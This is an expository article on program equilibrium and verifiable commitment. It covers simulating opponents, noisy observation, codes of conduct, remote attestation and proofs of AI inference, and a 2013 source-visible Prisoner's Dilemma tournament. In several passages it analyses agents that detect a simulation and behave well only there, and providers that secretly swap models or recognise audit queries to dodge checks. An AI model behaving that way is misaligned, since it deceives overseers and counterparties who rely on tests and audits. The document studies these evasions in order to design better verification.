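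Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each, after which one of them protects his share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and his partner would go to prison for a wrong guess, so without simulation she doesn't try to steal his share. If she can easily simulate him choosing the password, she will take the money. He expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them gets the 100.

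In other games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues show that working out whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general, but easy when simulation is cheap and the payoffs contain no exact ties or other coincidences.

### What a simulation has to get right

Simulating an agent requires source code that the other player can run, and the real agent has to run the same code. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply false source code, or change its code after sharing it. It may also refuse to share its code, to protect privacy or trade secrets.

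The simulated program also needs the same inputs as the real one, including any random numbers. If Bobble's system cheats only when an account holds more than \$50,000, a test with \$1,000 won't reveal the cheating. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice learns exactly what the system will do, including the result of any random choice. If the real run draws new random numbers, she learns only what the system might do, so a single good result is weaker evidence.

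Finally, the program must be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. Otherwise it can behave well in the simulation and cheat afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues consider the objection that a capable agent could always expose a simulation by performing a randomly chosen experiment. They expect the problem to grow as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable.

How much recognition the players can tolerate depends on how tempting it is to cheat. The following calculations are not from the papers. Suppose Column's program recognises a simulated run with probability $d$ and never mistakes a real run for a simulated one. Against an ε-grounded FairBot, it could cooperate when it recognises a simulation and defect otherwise. Column would then get

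$$3\big[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)d\big].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this exceeds the 2 from honest cooperation only if $d$ is above about 65%.

Alice has much less protection. Suppose Bobble's system recognises her simulation with probability $d$ and behaves honestly whenever it recognises it. Even if Alice simulates every time, a cheating system earns Bobble an average of $150d$, while an honest one earns 25. Once $d$ exceeds 1/6, Alice can't deter Bobble from cheating however often she simulates, so she walks out.

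## Commitments that are observed with error

In the blank-page example, a program could detect that it had nothing to read. But an inspection can also give a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one. A well-known result shows that, for ordinary players, even a tiny chance of such an error removes the benefit of committing. Programs can avoid this problem, but only if nobody can change them after the inspection.

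### A leader whom the follower almost always sees

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and slightly weakened the second. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of his example, with the leader's first:

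| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader's action. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they move at the same time, both play C and get 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's action before choosing his own, she can play S, and he will match it, which gives her 5.

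Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If the leader is certain to play S, the follower should play S after either signal, because a signal of c can only be an error. But then her action has no effect on his, and she can get 6 by switching to C. She therefore can't be certain to play S in equilibrium. If she is certain to play C, he plays C after either signal, and C is also her best choice, so this is an equilibrium.

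This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it gives the leader 4. The argument does not depend on the size of $\varepsilon$, so even an error rate of one in a million removes her whole advantage. Coordination in the electronic mail game breaks down just as suddenly when messages can be lost.

A small cost of observation has a similar effect. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay a little to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he couldn't observe it. A follower who is sure what he will find has no reason to pay, just as Alice wouldn't pay to simulate a system that was certain to behave well.

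### Equilibria in which the players randomise

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomisation. His game always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which is close to the equilibrium with perfect observation when the noise is small.

To find it, suppose the follower plays S after signal s, and after signal c plays S with probability $x$. The leader gains 2 whenever he plays S instead of C, and playing S costs her 1. She is therefore indifferent if playing S makes him exactly one half more likely to play S:

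$$(1-2\varepsilon)(1-x)=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

The follower is willing to randomise after observing c only if he then thinks S and C are equally likely. This happens when the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$, because a false c and a true c then both have probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

With an error rate of 1%, the leader plays S 99% of the time, the follower plays S 49% of the time after seeing the signal c, and the leader gets 4.99. At an error rate of $\varepsilon$ she gets $5-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 4.88 when the rate is 10%. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, so the leader's payoff declines gradually to 4.50 at an error rate of 25% and drops to 4 beyond that.

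But the leader can't count on this equilibrium. The one in which both always play C still exists, and there is a third in which she plays S with probability $\varepsilon$ and gets barely more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium she prefers.

Their reply also doesn't extend to every game. According to *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996), at least one outcome of the game without noise survives small noise in generic games, whose payoffs have no special coincidences. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) describes an exception in which the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. With slight noise, no equilibrium of that game comes close to the outcomes under perfect observation.

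### What people did

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. If both players chose S, the leader got 4.80 German marks and the follower got 2.40; if both chose C, they got 3.20 and 4.80; if only the leader chose C, 6.40 and 3.20; and if only the leader chose S, 1.60 and 0.80. These payoffs give the same equilibrium probabilities as Bagwell's.

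In the versions with noise, each leader sealed her choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters wrote the signal on the outside, and it was wrong for one chip or ten, depending on the version. The follower wrote his reply on the envelope before opening it. Each of the three versions had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 11 pairs played ten rounds with 10% noise.

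| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Beginners facing 10% noise behaved somewhat as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, but with experience most leaders chose S. They chose it more often with 1% noise than with none, and Huck and Müller suspect that students in the version without noise got bored. The randomised equilibrium predicts that leaders choose S 99% of the time with 1% noise and 90% of the time with 10% noise. Choices in the last rounds are statistically compatible with this, but the samples are small, and there were too few wrong signals to learn much about how followers respond to them. The 2000 published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers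 four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's action. After the signal s, they chose C in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always choose C. With 10% noise and a leader who always plays S, a follower who always believes the signal loses only 1.60 marks in one round out of ten. Believing the signal also makes commitment worthwhile, since a leader facing such followers expects 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C.

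### Replying after reading, and fixing the reply beforehand

Bagwell's follower already has an expectation about the leader's action when he reads the signal. Suppose he is 99.9% sure that she plays S, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. After seeing the signal c, he is still 91% sure that she played S, so he ignores the signal. The more firmly he expects S, the less any signal can change his mind. If the leader can't influence his choice through her action, she has no reason to play S.

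A program fixed beforehand has no such expectations. If its code specifies C after the signal c, it plays C, even if its owner would be almost certain that the signal was wrong.

The leader's advantage still disappears if the follower must write down his reply to each signal at the moment the leader chooses. If he expects her to play S, following the signal gets him $2-\varepsilon$ and writing "S after either signal" gets him 2, so he writes that rule. A program game differs because the leader's program can read the follower's rule and react to it.

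The reaction must also leave the follower worse off than the agreement would. In this game the leader can't hold the follower's payoff below 2, so if the agreement gives him only 2, he loses nothing when she catches him deviating. The following version, which isn't from the literature, gives him something to lose. Both players submit the same file, and each program receives a signal, wrong 1% of the time, about whether the other file is identical. The programs also share a random draw that selects C in 1% of games and S otherwise.

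```
Shared file:
    if the signal says that the other file is identical
        play the action that the shared draw selects
    otherwise, when running for the leader
        play S
    otherwise, when running for the follower
        play C
```

The follower gets 2.01 by submitting the agreed file and at most 2.0002 by submitting any other, because the leader's program usually detects the difference and stops playing C. The leader gets 4.97 from the agreed file and at most 4.02 from any other. Near-perfect observation is therefore worth nearly as much as perfect observation, and the programs need no private randomisation.

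### Codes of conduct

David Levine and several co-authors have built a general theory of players who respond to noisy signals of each other's rules. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, call such a rule a code of conduct. It states what every player should do after each signal. The game has three steps:

1. All players choose their codes at the same time and commit to them.
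2. Each player privately receives a signal, whose probabilities depend on the codes that everyone has chosen.
3. Each player takes the action that her own code prescribes for her signal.

As with programs, a player who changes her response also changes what the others may see.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the signal reads "same" or "different". It reads "different" with probability $p$ when the two codes are the same (a false alarm) and with probability $q$ when they differ. The code cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". With the reference payoffs, two players who use it get $2(1-p)$ each, and a player who always defects against it gets $3(1-q)$. The code is an equilibrium if

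$$q\;\ge\;\tfrac13+\tfrac23\,p.$$

Block and Levine's own payoffs give $q\ge\tfrac15+\tfrac45p$, because cooperation in their example costs a player 1 and gives the other 5 instead of 3.

In the reference game with 10% false alarms, this equilibrium exists as long as inspections detect at least 40% of other programs, and each player gets 1.8. Payoffs decline steadily as false alarms become more common. Missed detections don't lower payoffs unless the detection rate $q$ falls below the minimum, at which point the equilibrium no longer exists.

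Repetition makes the signal far more powerful. Suppose the players face each other for $T$ rounds, there are no false alarms, and the code says to cooperate until the other player defects, or to defect throughout after "different". The most tempting deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Block and Levine find that this doesn't pay in their game if $q$ is at least $1/(4T+2)$. The same calculation with the reference payoffs gives

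$$q\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2T+2}\qquad\text{for } T\ge 2.$$

For ten rounds this is 4.5%. Without inspection, backward induction rules out cooperation in that game unless the players' machines are limited. A player who deviates gains 1 if the other player doesn't notice, but if the other player sees the signal "different", the deviator loses everything that ten rounds of cooperation would have earned her.

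Their main theorem rests on a similar comparison. It concerns repeated games in which each player sees only a private, noisy signal of what the others did. Drew Fudenberg and Levine had earlier found approximate equilibria of such games, in which patient players could gain only a little by deviating. Block and Levine show that any chance of detecting a different code, however small, can turn these into exact equilibria, in which every deviation makes a player strictly worse off. For example, if deviating gains a player 0.001, a 1% chance of losing 2 is enough to deter her.

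The theorem covers payoffs that are at least as good for every player as some joint punishment. It requires that someone can observe evidence of any profitable deviation. If there are more than two players, they must also be able to pass on information even if one of them tries to block it.

Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, use the same idea to explain why a witness would tell the truth even when it leaves her worse off. In their example, people live for three periods. The young can give a gift to the middle-aged, and the old can report how the middle-aged person behaved when young, though reporting slightly lowers their own payoff. An old witness reports honestly because her code covers her whole life. If it hadn't included honest reports, the young giver might have noticed when she was middle-aged and withheld her gift.

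Players don't all need to see each other's code. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, prove a folk theorem for a game played once in which at least two other players reliably detect any player's deviation and can announce it publicly. One witness isn't enough, because the deviator could accuse the witness and the others wouldn't know whom to punish.

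### Which codes spread

A good signal doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are still in equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (1999, published 2007), Levine and Pesendorfer ask which rules survive when players mostly copy successful rules and very rarely invent new ones. Players meet in random pairs, and each receives a signal about whether the other uses the same rule. They keep to their rules because changing behaviour for a single meeting wouldn't be worthwhile.

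If players recognise their own rule without error, the population settles on rules that cooperate with themselves. For noisy signals, Levine and Pesendorfer study games in which an action $a$ costs the player $c(a)$ and gives the other player $b(a)$. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of signal $y$ between users of the same rule and $Q(y)$ its probability between users of different rules. The rules that survive choose, after each signal, the action that maximises

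$$\big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)\,b(a)\;-\;\big(P(y)+Q(y)\big)\,c(a).$$

These rules treat each signal as if half the population used a different rule, but almost everyone uses the same one. As a result, almost every punishment responds to a false alarm. Bagwell's follower would ignore those alarms, but a rule that did so here would do worse in competition with other rules because it would be generous to agents that use them.

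The Prisoner's Dilemma with the reference payoffs has this form, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. If the signal is right with probability $\alpha$ in both cases, the surviving rule cooperates after "same" when $3(2\alpha-1)>1$, or $\alpha>2/3$. Block and Levine's equilibrium condition requires only $\alpha\ge3/5$. At an accuracy of 63%, then, players who already use the cooperative code have no reason to leave it, but imitation leads the population to defection. (This comparison is not from the papers.)

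Two of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples are less encouraging. If players can also harm each other at a cost, then over a range of signal accuracies they refuse to trade with those who seem similar and attack those who seem different, which is worse than if they had no signals. And if one rule can look the same as any other, cooperation disappears. In the reference game, a program that always defects but looks like the agreed one makes $q$ equal to $p$, and the equilibrium condition then fails for every $p$ below 1. A high average detection rate therefore does not protect cooperation if a player can find one program that the inspection always misses.

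### If the owner can revise the program after reading

These results all require that a player can't change her code once the signals have arrived. Suppose instead that players can secretly do so. In the leader-follower game, when the follower's program receives a warning and is about to play C, its owner knows that the warning is almost certainly false, so he makes it play S. The leader expects this and plays C, so Bagwell's argument applies again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners would switch to defection and get 0, however accurate the inspection was.

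An occasional chance to revise does less damage. Suppose each owner can revise with probability $w$, which both know and neither can influence. (This case isn't from the literature either.) Two players who submit the agreed program get $2(1-p)(1-w)$ each, and one who submits a program that always defects gets $3(1-q)(1-w)$. The required detection rate doesn't change. With $p=0.1$ and $w=0.2$, the players get 1.44 each instead of 1.8. But if owners can choose $w$ in secret, each will want it as high as possible, because she avoids the loss from cooperating whenever she revises.

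An owner who can't revise her program may gain nothing from this unless she can prove it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a related problem with contracts. One party offers a contract and may later break it if the alternative is tempting enough, and only she knows how tempting it is. Under a standard restriction on how the other party interprets unexpected offers, she earns only what the least reliable type would earn if everyone knew its type. In Li's model, the other party reads the contract perfectly and is unsure only whether she will keep to it.

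Past behaviour can reduce this uncertainty under strict conditions. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a sender whose policy binds only some of the time and a receiver who never learns when. The receiver can still learn how reliable the policy's recommendations are overall from a certified sample of earlier recommendations. This works only if the sender couldn't influence the sample and the policy hasn't changed by the time the receiver relies on it.

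## When the running system may not be the inspected one

In Tennenholtz's setting, one shared computer displays the submitted files and also runs them. When each player uses her own machine, an inspector can read the displayed program without error while a different one acts. This can happen in four ways:

- The compiler, which translates source text into the machine code that runs, may add or change instructions.
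- A player may display one program and deploy another.
- She may deploy the displayed program and replace it after the inspection.
- The program may be the displayed one but depend on a neural network's weights, prompts, tools or data that the inspector hasn't read.

Any of these can give Row an undetectable deviation, because her behaviour changes while everything Column observes stays the same.

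### Source text and machine code

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson explained that a compiler can secretly insert instructions into the programs it translates. It can also insert them into new copies of itself, so even the compiler's own source code may look clean. Two machines could therefore compile identical CliqueBot source code and behave differently, and reading the source would not reveal why. Inspecting the machine code would avoid this problem, but machine code is much harder to understand.

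A test called diverse double-compiling uses a second, independent compiler to expose such tampering. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be a translation of its own source text, and the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect's source text with the independent compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code may look quite different from the suspect's.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source text again.
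3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the suspect corresponds to its source text, it and the compiler from step 1 are translations of the same program and should produce identical output from identical input. A match shows that the suspect is faithful to its source, provided that compilation is deterministic and the independent compiler doesn't contain the same hidden instructions. Researchers have demonstrated the test on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained malicious code. Someone still has to read the source text, because a match doesn't show that it is harmless.

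### Which program answers, and what it depends on

Users of a remote AI service usually see no code, only a model's name and its replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make to save money without customers noticing: running a smaller model, lowering the numerical precision, shortening the context, reducing the amount of reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

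*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines computational integrity as the assurance that an output came from running the claimed program on the given input. It distinguishes this from data integrity, which covers whether the program's data came from the stated source. A program with both can still act on false data if the source is wrong.

It also isn't always clear what counts as the program. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the agent someone configures with a prompt and tools, and both from the running instance. Two agents with the same weights can behave differently, and a credential for the running instance authenticates the container but not its contents.

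Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write code and run tests. If the agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its program file doesn't change, so a certificate tied to that file remains valid. Zhou proposes including a fingerprint of the complete tool list in the certificate and denying access when the current list no longer matches. For a closed-source tool, however, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so the owner could change the tool's code unnoticed.

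In a program game, the relevant program is everything that can affect the action. If Row's displayed program takes its instructions from a separate file, she in effect submits a new program whenever she edits that file.

### How often a check has to succeed

Checks don't have to be perfect to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each player's program cooperates unless a check warns it that the other player isn't running the cooperative program she displays. The check catches a defecting program with probability $d$ and raises a false alarm about an honest one with probability $f$. The payoffs compare as they did with Block and Levine's noisy signals, except that the signal now concerns whether the chosen code is running. Honesty therefore pays under the same condition,

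$$d\;\ge\;\frac13+\frac{2f}{3},$$

which is one third without false alarms and 40% when $f=0.1$.

A penalty lowers the requirement. (The calculations with penalties are not from the literature.) If a player loses a deposit worth $F$ whenever the check accuses her, the condition is

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{1+(2+F)f}{3+F}.$$

With a deposit of 7, this is 10% without false alarms and 19% when $f=0.1$. But false alarms also make honest players lose deposits, which lowers their expected payoff from 1.8 to 1.1 each when $f=0.1$.

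If the check's result arrives after Column's program has cooperated, Row keeps her payoff of 3, and only a later penalty can deter her. Without false alarms, deterrence requires $dF\ge1$, so a check that catches a third of cheats needs a penalty of at least 3. As with noisy signals, $d$ must be the detection rate for the substitution Row would choose, not an average.

### Remote attestation

A machine can provide evidence about its own program through remote attestation, a signed hardware statement to a distant party about which code was loaded in a protected part of the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure in three stages:

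1. **Measurement.** When the program loads, the platform computes a hash of its machine code. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, no other program shares.
2. **Signature.** After the program has turned an input into an output, it requests a statement. The statement contains the measurement and a hash of the input and output, and the platform signs it with a key that it keeps from the machine's user.
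3. **Comparison.** The distant party checks that the signature traces back to the platform's operator or manufacturer, such as Amazon or Intel. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects for the published program, and the other hash with the input and output it has seen.

If everything matches, the published program produced this output from this input. The statement must cover the output because a statement about the measurement alone would leave Row free to load another program afterwards. It must also be recent, a property that Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) call freshness in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. Column can ensure this by sending a new random number that Row's machine must include in the signed data.

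Column can calculate the expected measurement by compiling the published source text himself, but he then needs a trustworthy compiler and a build process that always produces the same bits. Comparing measurements instead of source text also changes what counts as an exact copy. Compilers normally discard comments, so two CliqueBots could cooperate even if one had an added comment, but they could defect if they were compiled with different compiler versions.

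Attestation replaces trust in Row with trust in whoever controls the signing key. Song notes that the verifier depends on the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain hardware. Attacks on the hardware can defeat the protection, so a valid signature is strong but not conclusive evidence, and it is much weaker evidence if Row also makes the chip.

The signature covers only what is inside the protected area. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's memory, its tools and the connection between its processor and graphics chip may lie outside that area, even when the model runs inside it.

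### A public wrapper around a private agent

Jin and colleagues use attestation to let a developer keep an AI agent secret while proving that a public program, called a guardrail, screens its inputs, replies or actions. They put the guardrail in a wrapper program, which the hardware measures. The developer then loads the secret agent into the wrapper, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper.

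They tested the design with OpenClaw agents that used GPT-5.1 and ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification exposed every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 altered statements and 100 altered replies. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The machine cost \$0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the protected area has to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory.

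These tests suggest a detection rate close to 1 for changes to the measured parts, far above the one third that the reference game requires. They don't measure how well the guardrail works. The content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe material in the experiments, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. A hostile developer might get past a guardrail whose code is public, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the unmeasured agent bypass it. The language model also runs outside the enclave, so users have to decide whether to trust the service that runs it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

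The same design would work better in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though they don't discuss this case. A public wrapper could choose the action itself, cooperating whenever the other side runs the same wrapper. The secret agent inside could then be anything, because it would not affect the action. A wrapper can enforce a choice between two actions exactly, whereas a guardrail has to classify text as dangerous or not.

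### Proofs of which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in hardware with trust in cryptography. A provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the provider must rewrite the computation as equations in modular arithmetic and show that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation because the proof must account for every intermediate value.

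The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Repeating this for each token, or word fragment, of a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Newer systems can prove many tokens together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes another.

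| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 13 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token |
| Tokens proved per second on one graphics processor | 2.6 | 44 | 110 |
| Proving time relative to ordinary inference | Not given | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | Under 0.2 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
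| Time to check a proof | Not given for this model | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |

The three systems ran on different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model that FlashProve uses. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they are meant mainly for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

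Both newer systems prove an integer-only version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can change with the hardware and how the server groups requests. In Sable, the integer model's preferred next token matches the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the preferred token of FlashProve's integer model at every position. A player who took every mismatch as evidence of cheating would have a false-alarm rate near 1, and honest players would almost never cooperate. To avoid this, the provider has to run the integer version, as Solberg's server does.

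FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks a single token, which must be the model's first choice. These limits are severe for a chatbot but matter less for a program that prints only "cooperate" or "defect". Even then, 1,024 tokens leave little room for the opponent's source code.

Like the systems it checks, the proof software may differ from the version that was inspected. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof language Lean and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three agree. The fast verifier has matched a verifier written in Lean on every test proof, but the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified.

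Checking only part of the computation takes less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method records a commitment to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through the network. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different values along those paths.

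Song's preprint proposes random checks of the ordinary floating-point computation. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song also excludes small changes that a provider makes to the output after running the full model. Song designed the checks to stop providers from running something cheaper, but a player in a program game has a different aim and could run the full model honestly, then change one word of the output.

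### Replays and statistical tests

A checker can also repeat the computation and compare the results. This requires the model's weights, the complete input (including hidden prompts) and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. Zhou shows how much a record of successful replays can establish. If a system departs from the declared model in a share $s$ of its interactions and every replay of such an interaction exposes it, the system passes $n$ random checks with probability $(1-s)^n$. For this to be at least $\alpha$,

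$$s\;\le\;1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, 100 successful checks put an upper bound of 3% on the share. Honest replays also differ slightly, so the checker has to allow some variation. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the consistency of their replies varied by a factor of 5.8, so no single tolerance will suit them all.

Statistical tests need only the replies and a reference copy of the model. Honest providers serve the same model in slightly different ways, which could cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore adjusts for differences in how randomly the model chooses its words, then counts the replies that remain very unlikely and compares their number with counts from a range of legitimate set-ups. The test met its false-alarm standard on all 26 ordinary honest services. A few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that replaced the model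 10% of the time. The requests cost only cents, and the test needed a few minutes on a graphics processor.

A provider that knows about such tests can try to evade them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that substitute a different model on only some requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect. It also recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise them and send them to the advertised model.

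These methods estimate how a system usually behaves, but in a one-shot game a single action decides the payoff. A system that departs from its declared model once in 1,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of passing 100 replay checks, even if each check catches any departure in the interaction it replays. If Row can choose when the departure happens, she will make it happen during the game.

| Check | What the checker relies on | Whether it can cover one particular action |
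|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The hardware and the holder of its signing key | Yes, if the signature covers the action |
| Full proof of inference | Cryptography and a correct verifier | Yes, if the system runs the integer model |
| Sampled proof | The same, plus a tolerated amount of error | Not reliably |
| Replay | Access to the weights, input and seed | Yes, if the checker replays that interaction |
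| Statistical test | A reference model and many replies | No |

Even conclusive evidence of which model ran can't rule out hidden behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

### When both sides send evidence

If both players use attestation, each program needs a rule for which measurement to accept from the other. Two different programs can't simply contain each other's hashes, because inserting the second program's hash into the first changes the first program's hash. Tennenholtz's shared file avoids this circularity because both machines run the same program, which compares the other machine's measurement with its own.

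A larger group of agents is harder to check. Forough and colleagues list how to produce evidence that covers a whole chain of agents as an open problem. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks verification for every agent after it.

With two agents, messages can still get lost. Row's program may have received Column's statement without confirmation that Row's own statement arrived. If each program requires a receipt, and then a receipt for the receipt, the exchange starts to resemble the electronic mail game.

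This example and its arithmetic are not from the literature. Row's machine sends its statement first, and Column's machine answers with its own. The machines then alternate receipts, each replying only if the previous message arrived. Each message is lost with probability 0.1. Only actions signed by the measured programs count. The shared file specifies the last message that the programs require. The program due to receive that message cooperates only if it arrives, and the other program cooperates once it receives the preceding message.

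| Last message required | Both cooperate | One cooperates alone | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (Column's statement) | 81% | Column, 9% | 1.89 | 1.53 |
| Third (Row's receipt) | 73% | Row, 8% | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| Fourth (Column's receipt) | 66% | Column, 7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| Tenth (Column's receipt) | 35% | Column, 4% | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The player who sends the last required message cooperates without knowing whether it arrived, and always has a 10% chance of cooperating alone. Further receipts don't reduce this risk; they only change which player faces it and make the whole exchange more likely to fail. The players together do best with no receipts beyond the two statements.

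A rule fixed in advance ends the chain of receipts, as in the electronic mail game with visible programs. A player who wanted to wait for one more receipt would have to submit a different program. That program would have a different measurement, so the other player's program would defect.

Another weakness is that attestation covers Row's program but not her network connection. If two messages are required, she could block Column's statement before it reaches her machine. Her program would treat the message as lost and defect, while Column's program, which had already received her statement, would cooperate. Row would get 2.7 on average instead of 1.89, without changing her program. If the file requires a third message, Column has the same opportunity. The blank-page example assumed that players couldn't influence whether a page arrived, but players who run their own machines may be able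 to.

A neutral third party can remove this temptation in some cases. Both programs send it their signed actions, and it carries out cooperation only if it receives both. Otherwise, it treats both players as defecting. Neither player can then gain by blocking a message, and each has an expected payoff of $2\times0.9^2=1.62$. The third party doesn't need to understand the programs, but it must control both actions. It could control two payments held in escrow, but probably not two armies.

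## Tournaments with programs written by people and by language models

A tournament organiser can act as the neutral third party. The organiser collects the programs, gives each one its opponent's source code and runs them all, so no player can display one program and run another. The players still have to write programs that make good use of the opponent's source code, which few managed to do in an open tournament in 2013.

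### The 2013 tournament

Members of the online forum LessWrong submitted 21 programs for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry in the programming language Scheme, which works like this:

```
Sample entry(other program):
    run the other program against a program that always cooperates
    if the other program cooperates there
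        cooperate
    otherwise
        defect
```

Two copies of the sample entry cooperate, and there is no endless regress because the program that always cooperates doesn't run anything. But the copies aren't in equilibrium, because a player could submit a program that cooperates only with that program and defects against everyone else. The sample entry would cooperate with the new program, which would defect, and the player would get 3 in the reference game.

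According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013), the three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and posted the averages in the comments, which changed the ranking:

| Entrant | What the program did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
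| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, but defected every time in the tournament | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.08 |

Chance had a large effect on the original scores. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26, but averaged about 26.1 each in the reruns. Examining opponents led to very little cooperation, but the two best programs in the reruns both did it.

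Running an opponent's program was also risky. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it more than once could exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The delay could lower a rival's score but didn't raise Quinn's. Quinn also added a test to detect whether the program was being simulated, but the test never worked. Several entrants protected their programs with timers.

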